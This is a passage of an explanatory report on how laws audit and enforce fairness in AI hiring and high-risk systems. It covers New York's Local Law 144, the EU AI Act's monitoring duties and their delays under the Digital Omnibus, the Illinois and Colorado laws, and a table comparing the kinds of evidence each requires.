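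Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its reviews and monitor whether employers renew their audits, but declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found or to study why it received so few complaints. The department also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account of the review broadly matches DLA Piper's.

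### After the first use

Employers in New York City must renew the audit every year, but the city's rule doesn't set a maximum age for the data, so an audit can meet the deadline without any new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found that some 2024 audits seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits. They could find 2024 updates for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a new ratio reflected a change in the tool.

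The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting information about its performance after the sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the Act's definition of this monitoring, which is that providers gather and review experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. This duty doesn't require providers to compare error rates between groups, so its value for fairness depends on what each provider decides to measure.

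The Commission was going to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. Under the Omnibus, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can then adapt their plans to rare outcomes or small groups, but they may also leave out comparisons that would make their products look bad.

Illinois law addresses the use of AI more directly. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Checking whether an employer has broken the prohibition requires examining real decisions.

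### Dates that have moved

EU legislators set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus took effect six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and decisions on welfare benefits. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

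Many systems already on the market when the duties begin will have longer to comply, or may never have to. A company can keep selling an existing model of its recruitment tool without meeting the duties unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption depends on whether the design changes, but a fairness result can become outdated even when the design stays the same. The exemption also gives companies a reason to postpone a redesign that might make a tool fairer.

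Colorado has also delayed its AI law, moving the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. As passed in 2024, the law required organisations that use high-risk AI for important decisions to assess the AI's impact every year and after substantial changes. Organisations should check the current statute before relying on these duties or dates.

### Process, numbers or evidence from use

| Law or document | Stage | What it calls for | Main kind of evidence | Binding? |
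|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act on diverse teams | Planning | Encouragement through codes of conduct | None required | No |
| NIST framework | All stages | A diverse team and a record of who took part | Process record | No |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | All stages | A bias profile | Process record | No |
| UK regulator's annex | All stages | Attention to sources of unfairness | Process record | Guidance on a binding duty |
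| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | All stages | Methods for reducing bias | Process record | No |
| AI Act on data | Design and development | An examination for bias and measures against it | Process record, with counts | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act on fundamental rights | Before first use | An assessment of risks to the people affected | Process record | From December 2027, for certain users |
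| Local Law 144 | Before use, then yearly | Impact ratios | Number, if possible from use | Yes |
| AI Act on monitoring | After sale | Information on performance | Evidence from use | Once the high-risk rules apply |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | In use | Notice and no discriminatory use | Evidence from use | Yes |

A buyer can make a voluntary document binding by writing it into a contract. The contract should name the evidence the buyer wants, because a statement that the supplier followed IEEE 7003 covers how the supplier worked, not whether the product misses more cases in one group than in another.

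### Do early duties reward paperwork?

Early duties apply while developers can still change a system easily, and a team that must keep records from the start can't later use missing records as an excuse. If the law required only evidence from use, some people would be subject to a possibly unfair system before anyone could act. For rare outcomes, gathering enough evidence could take years.

The main objection to early duties is that a company can often meet them without learning much about its system. New York's experience shows that requiring a number doesn't solve this. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. Because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, the employer could publish this figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination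 laws would still apply, but somebody would have to bring a case.

A ban on tools with ratios below 0.8 would prohibit the wrong tools, though it would be easy to enforce. It would prohibit the tool in the city's first example because of one decision about a group of 17 women, but allow the invented tool that finds suitable men twice as often as suitable women, because that tool's ratio is 1.00. These examples support American regulators' practice of treating the four-fifths guideline as a rule of thumb.

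An early duty would be more useful if it required evidence that could count against the system, such as the number of missing records in each group or error rates with the number of people each is based on, rather than a statement that the team "considered bias". Regulators could also require organisations to compare the risks they listed before launch with what monitoring found a year later, which would expose careless assessments.

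Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. They also want employers to state the tool's version and the dates of the data, and to keep old audits online, because some employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's report at the same web address.
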